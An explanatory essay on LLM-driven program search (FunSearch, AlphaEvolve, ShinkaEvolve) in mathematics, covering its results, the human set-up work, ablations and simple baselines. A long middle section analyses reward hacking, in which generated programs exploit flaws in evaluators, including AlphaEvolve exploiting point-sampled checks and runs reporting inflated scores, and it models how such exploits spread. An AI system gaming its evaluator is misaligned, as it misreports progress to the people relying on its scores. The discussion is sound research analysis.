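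In the reference list of *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations*, Kaporin describes his 4×4 scheme as having complex coefficients and being "exact up to the floating point tolerance", meaning that he had checked it to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. AlphaEvolve's rounded weights satisfy the equations exactly. Whether AlphaEvolve was first depends on how much that difference matters. Dumas and colleagues call Kaporin's scheme a "previous similar result".

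AlphaEvolve's method is unlikely to be a transformed version of Kaporin's. As Dumas and colleagues point out, Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) showed in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* that Kaporin's scheme can't be written without complex numbers. AlphaEvolve's can, so no choice of U, V and W turns one into the other. This supports the claim that the search produced a mathematical object nobody had written down. A language model wasn't needed to reach 48 multiplications, though, since one researcher also did it with a conventional solver.

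### The record on open problems

AlphaEvolve improved on the best methods listed in the white paper for 14 matrix formats, including the 4×4 case. Each improvement saves between one and three multiplications, or 1.3% to 4.5%. The count of 14 is slightly high, because it includes the format that Kaporin had also reported and 4×4 times 4×8 with 96 multiplications, which is two 4×4 products with 48 each.

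Besides matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems, mostly suggested by outside mathematicians. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them, beat it in about 20%, or roughly ten problems, and fell short in two or three. Many of the constructions it matched are probably optimal, so it could not have improved on them.

Georgiev and colleagues later reported results on 67 problems, again mostly matches with several improvements. Their study expands on the mathematics in the white paper, so adding the two totals would count some results twice. They found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when a problem had no smooth score to optimize. Both tallies also come from problems that suited the method, mainly those that ask for an object that maximizes or minimizes some quantity, so we can infer little about mathematics as a whole from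 a 20% success rate.

Breadth is the more impressive part of this record. Georgiev and colleagues needed a few hours at most, on average, to set up a problem, and they expect that a traditional computer search would take significantly longer to prepare from scratch. A specialist might well beat AlphaEvolve on any one of the problems, but would have trouble working through 67 of them in four areas.

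The gains themselves are mostly small:

| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for two 4×4 matrices | 49 | 48 | 2.0% |
| Side of a hexagon packed with smaller hexagons | 4.000 | 3.942 | 1.5% |
| Sums and differences of finite sets | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.2% |
| One of the autocorrelation inequalities | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8% |
| Balls touching a central ball in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 0.2% |
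| Total radius of 26 circles in a square | 2.6340 | 2.6358 | 0.07% |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | 0.380926 | 0.380924 | 0.0005% |

Some of the records were soon beaten. ShinkaEvolve improved on the 26-circle result within months, and *X-evolve* has improved on FunSearch's cap set bound, as has Lu's recursive construction if it is correct. When a similar system quickly beats a record, it suggests that the first search stopped short of the best answer. This is mildly encouraging for the optimistic view, because it means more searching could still find better results.

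### Ramsey and Zarankiewicz numbers

Percentages are a poor guide to improvement when the answer has to be a whole number. The Ramsey number R(s, t) is the smallest party size that guarantees s people who all know each other or t people who are all strangers. A single party with neither group proves a lower bound. For instance, if five people sit around a table and each knows only their two neighbours, no three all know each other and no three are all strangers, so R(3, 3) is more than 5. According to Bhan and colleagues, Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to raise the lower bounds for seven Ramsey numbers. The smallest possible improvement to any of these bounds is one person.

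The grid problem that Bhan and colleagues gave OpenEvolve is similar. A Zarankiewicz number is the most 1s a grid can hold without any three rows and three columns meeting only in 1s. Their evaluator gave a valid grid one point for each 1, doubled the points if the grid tied the best so far, and quadrupled them if it set a new best. Each program also had to produce a second grid, which could break the rule and earned up to half a point, with more for fewer violations. This could never outweigh an extra 1 in the main grid, but it could rank programs whose main grids scored the same, which gave the search a direction when it was stuck.

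For a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns, the search found a valid arrangement of 116 ones. A random grid with that many ones would break the rule about 446 times, by the formula Bhan and colleagues use to score violations. Other mathematicians had already proved that 117 is impossible, so 116 is the maximum. The search settled two more cases in the same way, with 121 ones in an 11×22 grid and 132 in a 12×22 grid. In each case, a grid with one fewer would have given only a lower bound. The search could not have proved the upper limits itself, because finding a good grid does not show that no better one exists.

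For another 41 grid sizes, Bhan and colleagues gave lower bounds that fall short of the proven upper bounds, in some cases by a single 1. As far as they know, these are the first explicit lower bounds published for those sizes rather than improvements on earlier ones. Some may be optimal, but others probably aren't, since the search also missed three of the seven known values.

### Small gains and new ideas

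Critics can fairly call many of these improvements polishing. The result for Erdős's problem changed in the sixth decimal place because of a slightly better arrangement of numbers, and it is hard to see what else anyone learns from the change. Georgiev and colleagues concede that human experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of their improvements. But a small gain on an old problem isn't necessarily a small achievement, because no larger gain is possible when the previous best is already close to the limit.

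A better test is whether a result gives mathematicians something they can use beyond the number itself. The clearest cases in Georgiev and colleagues involve Nikodym and Kakeya sets. Over a finite number system, a Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. A Nikodym set contains, for every point, a line through that point, except possibly the point itself. The aim in both problems is to make the set as small as possible.

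AlphaEvolve's Nikodym construction inspired a paper by Terence Tao, and its constructions for the related arithmetic Kakeya problem inspired another.

For Kakeya sets over finite fields, AlphaEvolve found a general construction in the form of a program. The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which proved that the construction works and derived an exact formula for the size of the set. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, then formalized the proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. This result is much more than a numerical improvement, and it comes closer than any of the others to discovery without people. But the researchers chose the problem and passed the construction from one system to the next, and only the formal proof had an automatic check that could guarantee the argument was right.

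## The case that people still do the decisive work

A more sceptical reading of these results is that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are optimisation tools that experts direct. An expert picks a problem that suits the tool, defines how to score solutions, points the search in a good direction and works out what the answer means. The tool does the long, tedious work between setting up the problem and interpreting the answer.

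### One project from start to finish

A project from late 2025 is a good test of this view, because the search surprised the experts and they published an unusually full account of it. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for pairs of permutations, which are orderings of a deck of n cards. One ordering counts as smaller than another if a series of swaps leads from the first to the second and every swap puts the deck further out of order. The two orderings and everything between them form a Bruhat interval. The researchers wanted pairs whose interval has the largest possible d-invariant, a number that roughly measures how complicated the interval is.

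The five mathematicians chose this problem themselves and had already worked on it. They knew the best possible values for decks of up to seven cards, and they had a handmade construction with a d-invariant of 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n. They wanted to know whether anything could beat it. The problem also suited the method because ten cards already give about 13 trillion pairs, but a computer can quickly and reliably calculate the d-invariant of any one of them.

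The researchers wrote the evaluator, which calculates the d-invariant and gives a low score to anything that isn't a pair of permutations. They usually started the search from a program that returned the unshuffled deck twice. In his lecture on FunSearch, Fawzi calls the choice of a good skeleton crucial, and for cap sets it probably was. The d-invariant search worked without a skeleton that guarantees valid output, because the low scores were enough to keep most programs valid.

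The researchers began with FunSearch and a cheap model, at a total cost of about $10. Within half an hour it found programs that came close to the handmade construction. One run, which scored programs only on 11 cards, produced a program that did well with 11 cards but badly with 13. A second run started from that program, used 13 cards, and fixed the problem by changing n//3 to n//4, where n is the number of cards and // means division rounded down. Each expression equals 3 at the deck size used in its run. The researchers tried different values by hand and found that a constant 3 worked best. The resulting program appeared to give 2n − 5 for every n. Neither run's scoring favoured programs that worked for every n, since each run tested only one deck size.

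The team then moved to AlphaEvolve, with help from Adam Zsolt Wagner at DeepMind. This time the evaluator averaged the d-invariant over every n from 10 to 50. In the prompt, the team gave the best known values as a target. In a second hint, they explained that the tests would include large decks, where searching wouldn't help, and asked for a general construction. They ended the prompt with encouragement. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who co-wrote the 67-problem study, says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that encouragement seems to improve AlphaEvolve's results, though he doesn't know why.

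After several hours, the best programs produced constructions whose d-invariant slightly exceeded 2n − 5 for most n but still seemed to grow at the same rate. The team left the search running overnight, and it found a construction whose d-invariant grows faster than any fixed multiple of n. The run scored 3,000 to 5,000 programs, and its model calls would have cost about $70 at public prices. If the team had stopped the search in the evening, they would have had a much smaller result.

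The winning program was long and cluttered. It contained an optimisation routine that the researchers believe almost never ran, and a search through many recursive constructions that always ended up using the same one. According to Quanta Magazine, Ellenberg realised that the program shrinks from about 50 lines to about five when the number of cards is a power of 2. For eight cards, the recipe is to write the numbers 0 to 7 in binary and reverse the digits, so that 001 becomes 100 and 1 becomes 4. This gives the ordering 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. The second ordering is the same list backwards. For n = 2ᵐ cards, the d-invariant of the pair is m × 2ᵐ⁻¹:

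| Cards | Handmade construction | AlphaEvolve's construction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 60 | 80 |
| 64 | 124 | 192 |

The two constructions tie at eight cards, so an evaluator that used only small decks could easily have missed the better one. People decided to score deck sizes up to 50.

The researchers then noticed that the interval between these two orderings is a hypercube, a cube in many dimensions, although they hadn't designed the search to find hypercubes. Within a few days they understood why the construction worked, and they proved that it gives a hypercube for every power of 2, whose dimension is at least half the largest possible. *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (2026) has since given a new proof.

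People did every part of this project except find the construction. Their own best attempt at that had fallen short, so it is hard to call everything else decisive and the search a mere tool. People also cannot always explain what the search finds. Ellenberg and colleagues say they still have no satisfying explanation of why FunSearch's 512-point cap set is so large, and that there may not be one.

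### What expert advice adds

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert in the problem. Their clearest example compares runs with and without a hint on the problem of finding small Nikodym sets in two dimensions. The plane over a number system with q elements has q² points, and when q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew of Nikodym sets that leave out about q^1.5 of them.

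Without a hint, AlphaEvolve's sets left out only on the order of q log q points. The team then reran the experiment, telling AlphaEvolve that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched the known result. For q = 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q^1.5 is about 1.03 million, so with the hint AlphaEvolve's sets left out roughly 11 times as many points, ignoring constants.

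The hint told the model only that a better answer existed, not how to find it. But somebody had to know that one existed, and on a truly open problem nobody does. The Bruhat search had no such hint, since its prompt gave only the best known values, and it still went far beyond them. The Nikodym result is a single comparison on a problem with a known answer, so it doesn't show how much hints help in general.

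Experts also improved on what AlphaEvolve found. In three dimensions, it built Nikodym sets from complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians switched to simpler surfaces, added some probabilistic ideas and got a better construction. AlphaProof formalised the Kakeya proof for three dimensions, where the steps were elementary, but people had to check the proofs for four and five dimensions themselves. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* reports that AlphaEvolve found graphs that improved one side of a bound on computational hardness, and that the researchers nearly closed the remaining gap, helped by algorithmic progress made without AI.

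Bérczi's *Evolving local corrections for global constructions in combinatorics* (2026) lists three tasks that remain for the mathematician: designing evaluators whose scores reflect the intended mathematics, interpreting the results as conjectures or proof sketches, and supplying the arguments that turn experiments into theorems. One of his problems is whether you can rebuild a network from all the smaller networks you get by deleting one point at a time and removing the labels. In about two days, AlphaEvolve produced an algorithm that rebuilt all 1,420 test networks of one type. Bérczi got a conjecture from this, but a theorem would still need a proof, because an untested network could be an exception.

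He ran about ten experiments per problem, each lasting from a few hours to two days. Between runs he improved the test sets, changed the scoring and closed loopholes that programs could exploit, as Georgiev and colleagues also had to. He found several short runs essential for this and preferred them to one long run.

### Davis's review of FunSearch

In January 2024, a few weeks after FunSearch's release, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that the excitement about it was unwarranted. He warned that he was no expert on language models or on AI in mathematics, but *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024) identified several real limitations.

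FunSearch doesn't tell its model what problem it is working on. The model sees two functions and writes a third, millions of times, while the evolutionary algorithm directs the search. Davis argued that even a model with superhuman mathematical ability would have no opportunity to use it. The Bruhat project supports him on FunSearch, since Ellenberg and colleagues saw no improvement when they tried larger models. His objection largely doesn't apply to AlphaEvolve, because its prompts can describe the problem and it benefits from stronger models. On the Nikodym problem, for example, a cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

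Davis also thought that letting a model invent new program skeletons was unlikely to be fruitful, and that there was essentially no reason to expect FunSearch or any related technique to help with practical problems in science and engineering. Both predictions now look wrong, because AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files and companies use it on such problems.

He asked which other problems the FunSearch team had tried, because their paper reported on only four and didn't say whether any others had failed. Georgiev and colleagues set out to report every problem they attempted, including those where AlphaEvolve fell short. Unreported failures are still a concern in the wider field. Terence Tao, their co-author, told Quanta Magazine that AI models are achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

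Davis also disputed the theory that FunSearch works because it favours solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning those that a very short program can produce. He pointed out that about 40 lines of code could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility, although the program would take impractically long to run. If shortness explained FunSearch's success, it should have produced something like that. This is a fair objection to the technical term, but it is weaker against the looser idea behind it, because FunSearch's time limit rules out brute force, and a program that is both short and fast still has to rely on a pattern.

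Davis made a stronger case about the work that people do. People had to supply the evaluator, the skeleton and the seed program. AlphaEvolve needs far less of a skeleton, but someone or something still has to provide the score.

He gave Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for noticing the symmetry in FunSearch's program and using it to improve the search. He also said no one could predict whether such a productive exchange would happen again. Another did happen, with Ellenberg, on the Bruhat problem. The percentage is rhetorical and can't be tested, but in both cases the code already contained the pattern when people read it.

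### How much human work is left

Defenders of the optimistic view can accept nearly all of this and reply that people do this work once per problem, while the search runs unattended. Bérczi's runs typically lasted 15 to 24 hours and produced more than 5,000 candidates. Spending one minute on each would take a person about 83 hours. In the 67-problem study, setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average, so a small amount of human work can lead to a large amount of search.

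The work may also require less specialised knowledge than the sceptics suggest. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have needed a few months to get any one of the study's results, whereas his team got comparable ones in a day or two without being experts in many of the fields. Bérczi, a geometer, was also working outside his main field. Expertise helps, and experts may get better results from the same system, but a competent mathematician can often get useful results without it.

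People sometimes intervene more than once per problem. Bérczi's runs, about ten per problem, included repeated changes to the evaluator, and the Bruhat team went through a round of FunSearch experiments before AlphaEvolve found the construction.

Models have started to do some of the set-up as well. AlphaEvolve's interface uses Gemini models to suggest and write the evaluator and the code that the search will change. Bérczi used these features extensively and also had AI tools outside AlphaEvolve write evaluators.

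*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) measured how good model-written evaluators can be. It used 30 tasks in which an AI agent must follow written instructions to change files and folders. People had already written a checking program for each task, and the benchmark's developers reported that each task and its checker took several hours of expert work. Models wrote an evaluator for every task without seeing the human-written checkers.

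The researchers then tested the evaluators on 122 results that agents produced later. The evaluators agreed with the human-written checkers on 113, rejected six correct results and accepted three incorrect ones. The wrong acceptances are more worrying, because a search stops or builds on whatever its evaluator accepts. All three came from the weaker of two agents. The evaluators accepted only 21 of that agent's results, so one acceptance in seven was a mistake.

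Even so, the evaluators were good enough to be useful. When the system used them to improve the weaker agent's workflow, the number of tasks the agent completed correctly rose from 6 to 18, according to the human-written checkers. Database tasks were harder. The models produced evaluators for 18 of 21, and 15 of those were accurate enough for the next stage of the study.

This is good evidence that models can draft evaluators for tasks with a clear, observable result, but it covers office-style computer work and no mathematics. The work also still depended on people, because Li and colleagues used the human-written checkers to decide which evaluators were good enough and to find the three wrong acceptances, which led to revisions. They acknowledge that a system without such checkers would need another way to detect these mistakes.

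### No human inside the loop and no human input

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "no human inside the loop" and "no human input" as the same claim. The first means that nobody proposes, judges or selects programs once a search starts. The second means that nobody chose the problem, supplied or checked the evaluator, gave hints, or decided when to change course.

The overnight Bruhat run relied on plenty of human input, though no one intervened while it ran. Bérczi's individual runs were also unattended, but between runs he studied the results and revised the evaluator. People may do less of the set-up when models write the evaluators, but Li and colleagues still used a human-written checker to determine which evaluators were good enough.

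FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are strong evidence that a search can improve programs for a fixed problem without a human in the loop. To show that AI can improve with no human input, a system would also have to choose worthwhile problems and detect errors in its own evaluator, and neither project left both jobs to a machine.

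## The case that strong search finds the evaluator's mistakes

A search keeps whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong. Suppose the model in the nine-point cap set example could rewrite the whole program, and the person who wrote the evaluator had forgotten to check for lines. A program that returned all nine points would score 9, while the best valid answer scores 4. The search would keep the useless program and build on it.

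An evaluator exploit is a program that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator, without solving the task. AI researchers also call this reward hacking, and it predates today's language models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mentions an agent from 2016 that got high scores in a racing game without completing the course. A common view in AI safety is that any search optimizes for whatever its evaluator measures, including the evaluator's mistakes, and that more searching makes the problem worse.

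### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In program search the measure is the score, which is called a proxy when it stands in for something else people want.

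Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four forms of the law. Two of them can arise from selection alone, with nobody trying to game the measure:

- **Regressional.** Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to push the score up.
- **Extremal.** Selection leads to unusual cases, where the score and the goal no longer go together as they did in ordinary ones.

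*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, illustrates the regressional form with a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. The paper treats this form as the easiest to handle because statistics can correct for it. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the change is sudden.

An evaluator that takes a shortcut can fail in the extremal way. Suppose the task is to find a curve that never dips below zero between x = 0 and x = 1 and has the smallest possible area under it. The evaluator computes the area exactly, but it checks the height only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. For the smooth curves that people would normally try, this works well. But the curve

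`f(x) = −A sin²(100πx)`

is zero at all 101 points and negative everywhere between them. Its area is −A/2, so a larger A always gives a better score, although no valid curve has an area below 0. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes of this kind, in evaluators that tested at separate points whether something stayed positive.

### When half of the gain is real

The regressional form has simple mathematics. Let a program's score S be its true quality Q plus an error E:

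`S = Q + E`

Suppose Q and E are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and equal variance. If a program scores 4, quality and error have contributed equally on average, so the best guess for its quality is 2. More generally,

`average Q for a given S = S × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E))`

If program quality and evaluator error have equal variances, half of the top program's apparent advantage is real on average. Eric Neyman's essay *How much do you believe your results* (2023) works through the same arithmetic for 2,000 imaginary medical trials. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of quality, its variance is nine times as large, and a tenth of the advantage is real on average.

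This is disappointing but fairly harmless, because the program with the highest score is still the best choice and a longer search still finds better programs. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the correlation between score and quality fades among the top candidates, but extremely slowly.

### When the gain disappears

Extreme errors are very rare when errors are normally distributed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so a strong search can give a completely different result.

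The table compares normal error with heavy-tailed error. In both cases, quality has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The normal error has this same distribution, while the heavy-tailed error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1.

| Programs accepted | Average quality, normal error | Average quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 1 in 10 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
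| Top 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top 1 in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

When the evaluator's error is heavy-tailed, a little selection helps, but a lot of selection undoes the benefit. The heavy-tailed error has the smaller variance, 0.75 compared with 1, so across all programs the scores of the evaluator with that error follow quality more closely. A test on ordinary programs would therefore favour the evaluator that fails under strong search.

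Kwa and colleagues proved that this happens under three conditions:

1. Q and E are independent, and Q has a finite mean.
2. E is subexponential. This means that, for very large x, the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed x as a single error. A huge total then almost always comes from one huge error.
3. Q has a much lighter tail than E. For some p greater than 1, the ratio `tᵖ × P(Q > t) / P(E > t)` approaches 0 as t grows.

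Then, as the threshold t rises,

`average Q among programs with S ≥ t → average Q among all programs`

In the table's example, a program could score 100 because its quality is extremely high or because the evaluator's error is extremely large. The large error is so much more likely that almost every program with that score has ordinary quality, so the search has gained nothing.

They also proved an opposite result, in which the average quality of the selected programs grows without limit. This happens if P(E > t + 1) / P(E > t) approaches 0 as t grows, as it does for normally distributed errors, and Q is independent of E with a finite mean and no upper limit. Whether strong search is worthwhile can therefore depend on errors too rare to show up in an ordinary test.

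El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If score and quality have correlation ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, that limit is the top 14%. The rule is rough, and in the table's example it would mean keeping the top 87%, although the top 10% are much better.

If quality and error are independent, even the most extreme selection does no worse on average than picking a program at random. It can do worse when they are linked, for example when programs that exploit the evaluator do little real work, so that large errors go with low quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses a case of this kind, in which quality averages 1 and can't fall below 0. In one version of their formula, doubling an already high selection threshold cuts the average quality of the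 selected candidates to about a quarter of its previous value, so the average approaches 0 as the threshold rises.

The theorems assume that candidates come from a fixed distribution and that the search only raises the threshold, whereas FunSearch and AlphaEvolve create new candidates from earlier ones. It is also unclear how often real evaluators have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues looked at two reward models, which are neural networks that predict how people would rate a language model's answers, and found mostly light tails.

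Evaluators made of code may be different, because their errors can be zero for most programs and enormous for a few. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports scores above 10 billion on the 26-circle problem, where the best valid scores are about 2.636.

### A rare exploit in a long search

Suppose each program the model writes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an exploit. If the chances are independent, the probability that n programs include at least one is

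`1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ`

| Programs sampled | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% |

Suppose about one in 10,000 sampled programs exploits a mistake in the evaluator. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples, so it would run a serious risk of producing such a program, and FunSearch, which needed millions, would almost certainly produce one. Someone who tested the evaluator by reading 300 programs would have only about a 3% chance of seeing one, so the evaluator could look reliable in testing and still fail during the search.

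One program in 3,000 that exploits the evaluator would hardly affect the average score, but if its score is inflated enough, a search for the highest score will select it.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, and the chance changes during a real search. It may fall if the search settles on a legitimate approach that leaves little room for exploits, but it rises sharply once an exploit enters the program database.

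### How an exploit spreads

An exploit with a high score soon becomes a parent. The model then sees it in the prompt as the best example so far and has to improve on it. A small change to the exploit will often keep the flaw that earned the score, and may exploit it further. A kind of program that first appeared by accident, once in 10,000 attempts, can therefore become the most common kind.

FunSearch favored high-scoring programs so strongly that an exploit that scored modestly higher than the other programs on its island would take over that island almost immediately. The island would then survive every reset and could supply the program used to restart an emptied island. On average, the exploit would occupy two of the ten islands after the first reset and about four after the second. Separate islands preserve variety among programs that don't exploit the evaluator, but they would only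 delay the exploit's spread.

A different selection rule can slow the spread of an exploit. In ShinkaEvolve's parent formula, a program that scores 10 billion gets at most twice the weight of a median-scoring program with the same number of offspring. The formula also reduces a program's weight as it produces more offspring, but this has limited effect because each new copy of the exploit starts with none.

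Ishibashi and colleagues argue that a single exploit can dominate parent selection and make the rest of the search practically meaningless. Their experiment gives little support for such a strong claim. They ran their system with and without a second model that looked for exploits and removed them. They say that removing exploits improved their stronger model's results, but their table doesn't show this. In one comparison the best valid score was 2.63599 either way, and in another it was slightly higher without removal.

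An exploit can waste much of a search without ruining all of it. But the experiment covered one problem with two runs per setting, so it can't rule out serious damage elsewhere. The system also drew 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring 80% of programs, which may have kept programs that didn't use the exploit in the search.

### Where there is no error to select

Defenders of program search can reasonably reply that if the evaluator computes exactly what people want, E is zero for every program. Score and quality are then the same, so a stronger search can only find better answers. FunSearch's cap sets and AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method are safe from evaluator error because anyone can check them exactly.

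The optimists' best evidence comes from these cases, and Goodhart's law gives no reason to doubt it. The remaining danger is a mistake in the evaluator's code, such as the missing check for lines, but an independent check of the final answer can usually catch that.

An evaluator that measures one goal exactly can still be only a proxy for another. Bhan and colleagues' evaluator measured Zarankiewicz grids exactly, but it was a poor measure of the grid-building algorithms they also wanted, since a program that printed a finished grid could score as well as one that built it.

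Many practical problems have no exact evaluator. Coolblue scored forecasting programs on past demand, but the company needs good forecasts of future demand. A program can gain an advantage by fitting accidental features of past demand and lose it the next month, even if the evaluator's code is correct.

### What the view predicts

If this view is right, exploits should be common where the evaluator takes shortcuts or measures a proxy, and rare where it computes the desired quantity exactly. Long searches should also find exploits more often than short ones when both use the same flawed evaluator.

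Stronger models should also find more of an evaluator's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged the models in its experiments too weak to manipulate the proxy reward model deliberately, and warned that its findings might not hold for more capable ones. Ishibashi and colleagues found exploits by the stronger of their two models and none by the weaker, which fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it.

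Another way to test the view is to compare the score with performance on held-out cases, which the search never used. If errors behave like independent normal noise, the real gain should be smaller than the apparent one but keep growing. If they are heavy-tailed, held-out performance should improve at first and then fall back while the score continues to rise.

Sudden, very large improvements should be the least trustworthy. In one of Neyman's examples, some trials are noisier than others, and the reader doesn't know how noisy each one is. A result of about 2.8 gives the highest estimate of true quality, 0.57. Higher results give lower estimates, because they are more likely to come from unusually noisy trials. By the same reasoning, a program that suddenly scores far above all the others deserves a closer look before the search uses it as a parent.

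The view would be much weaker if long searches with imperfect evaluators regularly produced large gains that fully persisted on held-out tests.

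## Whether the gains come from evolution, the model or the set-up

A good result from a search like AlphaEvolve could have any of three explanations. The language model may be good at writing optimisation code. Evolution, which builds new programs on the best earlier ones, may take the search further than the model could get in one step. Or most of the gain may come from the set-up that people provide, which includes the framing of the problem, the prompt, the skeleton and the seed program. The optimistic view relies on the first two explanations, because the model and evolution keep working after people leave. If the set-up matters most, the results are better evidence of what people can achieve with search than of improvement without people.

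### Removing one part at a time

Developers usually test this with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system and leave the rest running. Romera-Paredes and colleagues did this for FunSearch on one of the admissible sets behind their cap set bounds, with n = 15 and w = 10. A full-size set contains 3,003 strings. They ran each version five times:

| Version | Runs that found the full-size set |
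|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution: the same starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder instead of Codey as the model | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

The counts are weak evidence. If two versions were equally good and two of their ten combined runs succeeded, both successes would come from the complete version by chance 2 times in 9. The average set sizes are more informative, and by that measure removing the skeleton or the evolution hurt performance the most.

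The comparison with random edits is the most convincing. The researchers designed edits that could in principle reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, then let the search generate more than 50 million programs. Every run stalled at least 240 strings short. FunSearch needed a language model, but not an especially good one, since StarCoder's sets still beat the previous bound on the cap set capacity. The random edits also did better than the researchers expected, which they took as a sign of how much the skeleton and the evolution contribute.

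Novikov and colleagues ran similar tests on AlphaEvolve, with three runs per version. On the search for faster matrix multiplication, they removed five things in turn: evolution, the background information in the prompt, the evolution of prompts, the stronger model, and the freedom to change the whole file (the restricted version could change only the loss function). On kissing numbers, which count how many equal balls can touch a central one, they removed only evolution and the background information. Every removal made the results worse. They show this as curves and don't give numbers for the size of each effect. AlphaEvolve had set records on both problems.

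Ablations of this kind can't show what share of the gain came from each part. If a result needs both evolution and a strong model, removing either one loses the whole gain, so the two losses add up to 200% of it. The ablations by Novikov and colleagues show only that, on matrix multiplication, each part helped when all the others were present.

### Sampling without selecting the best programs

A tougher test is whether something much simpler does equally well. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two baselines on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models, the same plain prompts and a budget of $20 per problem.

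The first baseline, random sampling, repeatedly gives the model the same prompt and keeps the best program. The second, sequential sampling, has the model write 20 programs, then picks three at random from those that ran, regardless of score. It shows these three and their scores in the prompt for the next 20, so the model builds on earlier programs. After ten rounds it starts over.

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and random sampling did so on four. The table adds AlphaEvolve's published results and the size of the object each problem asks for:

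| Problem (better direction) | Numbers in the answer | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 3 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 22 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Ratio of longest to shortest distance (lower) | 32 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| 26 circles in a square (higher) | 78 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
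| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | no limit | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | no limit | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | no limit | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | no limit | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | thousands | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

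Sequential sampling equalled or beat AlphaEvolve for $20 on every problem whose answer consists of 78 numbers or fewer. No $20 method caught up on the five problems whose answers can be much larger, and none came close on kissing numbers. AlphaEvolve probably had a far bigger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so its lead on the large problems may not be due to evolution. ShinkaEvolve, which does select good parents, beat sequential sampling on only two of the five large problems.

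The main weakness is that ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, because the runs were expensive. A second run could easily change a score of six out of nine. But Gideoni and colleagues tuned ShinkaEvolve's settings to help it, and Risi works at Sakana AI, the company that built it, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

The baselines were also competitive on other tasks. On ten programming-contest problems that ask for good approximate solutions, with 50 programs per method, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten data-science competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a specialised system, in six, and random sampling beat it in two. Programs for those competitions almost always crashed at first, so both baselines needed an extra step in which the model read the error messages and fixed its code. On a task that asked for ways of combining model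 calls to answer mathematics questions, random sampling and ShinkaEvolve were indistinguishable once the researchers had tested the winning programs ten times each, with ShinkaEvolve's ahead 49% of the time.

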